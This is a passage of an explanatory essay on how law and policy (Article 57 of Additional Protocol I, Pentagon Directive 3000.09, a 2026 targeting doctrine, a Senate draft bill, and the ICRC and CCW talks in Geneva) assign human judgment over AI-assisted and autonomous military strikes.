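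Even complete records don't guarantee fair blame. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Searchers recovered the flight recorders two years later. The official report described failures of equipment, feedback and training as well as the crew's errors, but American news headlines mostly focused on the pilots.

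Investigators also have to be able to publish what they find. The Pentagon has still not released its report on the school in Minab.

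## What law and policy require of each role

For most countries, the main legal standard for judging a strike is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but both accept that attackers must take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

### Article 57 and who has to judge

The article places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must call off an attack once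 it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

In the case of the truck beside the barn, sending a drone for a second look was verification, and picking a small missile over a large bomb was a choice of means. Steering the missile away from a child would be calling off the attack.

Lawyers disagree about whether a person has to make these judgments for each target. Some read Article 57 as requiring a human decision, while others read it as requiring an adequate assessment, much of which a machine may carry out.

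The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has long argued that these duties fall on people, who can't transfer them to a machine. The wording gives this some support, since people are the ones who plan and decide. Proportionality judgments are also hard to delegate to a machine, because the value of destroying a launcher can change overnight when a convoy passes. If nobody is watching, it can't become apparent that an attack has gone wrong.

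The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also places the duties on people, but it concludes that the weapon itself doesn't have to make legal judgments, because the person who uses it is responsible for using it lawfully. On this view, a commander who knows how often a classifier is right in the area where it is being used may count as having verified its targets, much as a gunner relies on radar. Defenders can also point out that artillery shells can't be recalled once fired, and that this doesn't make them unlawful.

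Whether a human decided on an attack depends on what counts as one attack. If a drone's six-hour hunt is a single attack, the commander decided on it when she released the drone, but if each strike is a separate attack, nobody decided on most of them. The protocol defines attacks only as acts of violence against the adversary, which doesn't settle whether a hunt is one attack or several.

The invented classifier from the first section would fail under either view, because only nine of its 39 nominations were launchers. If a much better classifier, say one that is right 999 times in 1,000, were used in an uninhabited desert, the second view would probably permit the hunt and the first would not. The second view seems the more natural reading for a two-minute attack on a known launcher. It is less convincing for a long search, because the article requires attackers to verify "the objectives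 to be attacked", and a commander who doesn't yet know what those are has verified only a method of finding them.

Decision-support systems seem to avoid the problem, since a person formally decides on each strike. The dispute is then over how much checking is "feasible", which states generally take to mean practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. A Patriot crew with ten seconds can't do much checking, but the staff who prepared the strike on the school in Minab could have obtained a recent satellite image. The Israeli officer B. says he spent 20 seconds on each name, though his army could have given him more time. Lack of time is a much weaker excuse if commanders cause the hurry by ordering a thousand strikes in a day.

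Better software could make the duty stricter. Bloomberg News reports that some targeting experts hope software will check each target against public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. An army with such a tool could hardly claim that the check wasn't feasible.

Article 36 of the protocol requires states to determine, before they adopt a new weapon, whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This duty clearly covers a drone that picks its own targets, but lawyers can argue about whether it covers a program that only recommends targets, because the article refers to weapons and to means and methods of warfare.

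### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the United States explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the place and the kind of fighting. It added that human judgment need not mean manual control, and that people can also exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

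Most of the directive's specific duties apply before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Testers must show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request the operator's input. A six-hour search for targets could meet all of these conditions.

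The directive exempts some supervised weapons from the senior review, including those that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, which leave a supervisor the least time to stop a wrong shot. The exemption is still defensible because it covers weapons aimed at objects such as missiles, and the alternative may be losing the ship.

The directive governs weapons, so it largely leaves out decision-support systems such as the Maven Smart System. Anyone who approves targets that these systems recommend must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the directive's review would not test whether that person had enough time or evidence to make that decision.

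DiNapoli, the Army lawyer who wants the Pentagon to stop describing human control in terms of loops, argues for an American standard of meaningful human control. He complains that "in the loop" sets no minimum for the human's contribution, and the same is true of the directive's term "appropriate". If the new standard required enough information, time and power to refuse, an officer who approves a strike in four seconds based on a yellow box would fail it, whereas the directive allows the Pentagon to decide that four seconds was appropriate.

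The word "meaningful" wouldn't help much by itself, since a general could call four seconds meaningful too. The Pentagon also has reason to be wary of "control", which may imply that a person must steer the weapon until impact. That would rule out missiles the Pentagon has used for decades. Philosophers have tried to define the phrase more precisely, as the previous section described, but their conditions don't specify how long an officer should look at a file. DiNapoli's proposal would help most if the Pentagon attached testable requirements to it, such as a second source of evidence whenever people may be near the target.

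### What Washington changed in 2026

In January 2026 a Pentagon memo announced that the department would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

The Pentagon made a more specific change in April, when it approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. The document is unclassified but hasn't been released; Bloomberg News reviewed a copy. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions". It predicts that these will evolve into "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

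In the terms used here, the first step moves the human from in the loop to on the loop, and the second would take the human out of it. How much the first step matters depends on which actions the AI initiates. Software that sends a drone to look under a tarpaulin initiates an action, as does software that launches a missile, but few people would object to the drone. A chapter about the future doesn't authorise anyone to field such a missile-launching weapon, which would still have to satisfy the directive.

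The same edition warns that relying exclusively on AI creates "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, though it doesn't supply them. It also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for complying with the law, whatever tools they use. The edition has new material on reducing civilian harm, although the department had cut most of the staff who do that work.

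When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, promised to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". These statements describe current practice, so they don't contradict the doctrine's new chapter, which describes the future. But they aren't rules, and the official didn't define a critical decision. The directive contains no rule requiring human approval, so the department could change its practice without breaking such a rule.

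In June, President Trump issued a national security memorandum that reportedly ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that passed in early September. As of early December, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to what American policy requires.

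Meanwhile the Pentagon has been setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to use such weapons. On 2 December, two months after Pete Hegseth proposed the command, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines.

In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published some evidence of how well the department follows its existing guidance. It surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different AI weapon or tool, about six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 memo, which include verification and real-time monitoring. Most of the officials had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. But four said their project's requirements didn't align with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the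 system after deployment, KJZZ reported.

Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common these problems are. The tenets are also non-binding guidance. Still, monitoring for patterns of error is the kind of supervision people do best, and the Pentagon division that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

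### The Senate's draft rules

Congress may turn part of this policy into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which includes new rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specifies some of what that involves. Under the draft, human operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end its operation. Fail-safes must allow manual control, and the people in charge must receive adequate monitoring data. The system must also keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

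These rules would require a human on the loop more clearly than anything in the directive, but they wouldn't require a human to approve each strike. They also wouldn't settle how much jamming is compatible with supervision. A drone that loses its link for the last 20 seconds has a supervisor for nearly all of its flight. But if a drone searches for targets for six hours behind enemy jammers, it has no supervisor in practice, even if its manual describes a way to stop it. The Pentagon or a court would have to decide whether such a drone allows supervision.

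The record-keeping rule would help investigators learn what an approver saw and why the software marked the truck. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the army had collected Patriot's close calls from 1991 this way, someone might have noticed the weakness before 2003.

The committee urged the armed forces to "maximize uses" of AI. Its only categorical ban covers the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also proposed banning AI in nuclear targeting, but the draft leaves that out. Much of the protection would depend on the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to confirm that systems work as expected. However, the department's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds.

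None of this was law by early December, as far as public reports show. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Negotiators were still working in the second half of November on a text both chambers could pass, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill together with the defence budget (Defense Daily's *Kaine*). The budget was the harder dispute, and Democrats had just won both chambers for the next Congress, so the bill faced what Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called an "uncertain and politically complicated future". Negotiators could still weaken or drop the autonomy rules.

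### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic tried to set a stricter limit by contract, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk for refusing to drop it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

By their own accounts, the Pentagon and Anthropic largely agreed about current practice, since the Pentagon maintains that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Anthropic's terms also allowed decision support, and the Pentagon used the company's tools in the operations against Iran. The terms mattered more for the future that the targeting doctrine describes, because the Pentagon can change its own directive at any time but needs the other party's agreement to change a contract.

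Critics can fairly object to a company holding that kind of veto, because voters can't remove Anthropic's executives and an army that depends on a supplier's permission may lose the use of a weapon in the middle of a war. But a developer may know better than a general how its model fails, and it would be partly responsible for the results if it sold a product for a use it considered unsafe.

Amodei's point about reliability would also stop applying once the models were good enough. His view that humans should make the final decision could still apply then, if he means it as a moral requirement and not just as a precaution against unreliable software.

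### What other governments will accept

Britain's Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Its 2022 AI policy explains that this could mean real-time supervision, or control through limits that people set on the system's operation beforehand. The policy therefore treats a person on the loop and a person who acts before the attack as alternatives. A commander could satisfy it by confining the launcher hunt to one road for two hours, even if nobody supervised the hunt in real time.

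In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China defined the weapons that concern it much more narrowly, by five basic characteristics: the weapon is lethal, runs without human intervention or control throughout its task, can't be terminated once started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a ban limited to weapons with all five characteristics would apply to almost nothing in this debate. It wouldn't cover a drone that accepts a recall order, for example, because its task can be stopped.

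Russia's objection is broader. At a UN meeting in September 2026, its delegate said he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. He accepted that human control is important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose the "specific forms and methods" of that control, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. A state could then limit human control to judgment before deployment.

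The ICRC's working paper for the talks, ICRC (2026), recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and limiting other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and missile launchers. A person would have to select ordinary objects that become lawful targets because of their use or location, such as a farmhouse that serves as a headquarters.

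This fits the earlier arguments about knowledge quite well, because a launcher is fairly easy to recognise by its shape, while the use of a farmhouse depends on facts that may not show in any picture. The ban on targeting people would in effect require a human in the loop for those attacks, and it would have forbidden the reported drone test on soldiers near Bakhmut. But the proposal has a gap. A drone that attacks a launcher without human approval would kill the crew without targeting them directly, even if they had just left the cab waving a shirt to surrender.

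### The talks in Geneva

States discuss these issues under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on the elements of a possible agreement and adopted them on 4 September. According to the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, the elements would require control and human judgment to ensure that states comply with the law. They also include measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life and would require that people can understand its use and expected effects.

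The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) required states not to acquire autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures. It also contained a provision on "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

Where that phrase appeared in the text reflected the dispute over Article 57. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair moved it from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. A state that believes Article 57 already requires a human decision would want the phrase in the part on existing law. The move suggests that the chair couldn't count on general agreement that the duty already exists, though it doesn't settle the legal question.

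Several governments commented on the September text as soon as they had accepted it. Turkey's delegate said for the record that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use (United Nations). Austria complained that a few delegations had gotten important paragraphs deleted at the last minute, and wanted negotiations on a binding protocol. Britain welcomed the consensus and hoped to preserve it. China supported further work on rules and a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not ask for a treaty.

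The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged delegates to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026). CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations.

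About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Delegates argued through the night over a few words, and the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to work out new rules within two years. The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

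The experts will also recommend the instrument's legal form. A News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, insisted a binding instrument is "still open; it's not closed", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both are right, but the consensus rule favours a treaty's opponents, because one state can block it in 2028 as easily as in 2026. Farge mentions some observers and former officers who want states to consider a process outside the convention. Such a process could produce a strict treaty quickly, though probably without the countries that build most of the weapons.

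### The texts compared by role

| Text | Approval of each strike | Supervision with power to stop | Judgment before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 (binding on parties) | Disputed | Attackers must call off an attack once an error becomes apparent | Required: verification and choice of weapon |
| Directive 3000.09 (US policy in force) | Not required | Not required in general | Required: design, tests and, for many systems, senior review |
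| Senate committee draft (not law) | Not required | Required | Required: tests and review |
| British policy of 2022 | Not required | One acceptable form of involvement | The other acceptable form |
| ICRC proposal (not law) | Required in effect when people are the target | Required for other autonomous weapons | Required: limits on targets, time and place |
| Experts' elements of September 2026 (not binding) | Not clearly required | Form left to later talks | Required at various stages of a weapon's life |

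The ICRC's entries on supervision and on time and place come from recommendations it has made since 2021.

Judgment before the attack is the only role that every text in the table requires or accepts. It is also the easiest for governments to agree on, because it doesn't slow them down in battle. Officials promise approval of each strike more often than any other role, but neither the directive nor the Senate draft requires it.

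Suppose an American commander wants to send a drone into the valley for six hours to hunt launchers, with no link to anyone. The directive would allow this if the system had passed its reviews and she had limited the area and time. Under the Senate draft, she would probably need a link and someone watching. The ICRC would also want supervision, and would forbid her to add enemy soldiers to the target list. Whether Article 57 allows the hunt depends on who has to verify each target, which is disputed.

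The texts cover the officer with the yellow box less well. She approves every strike, so she would satisfy even a rule requiring a human in the loop. Neither Article 57 nor the directive sets a minimum time for a review. A lawyer's best argument against her four-second review is that Article 57 required her to do everything feasible to verify the target, and she could have asked for a drone.
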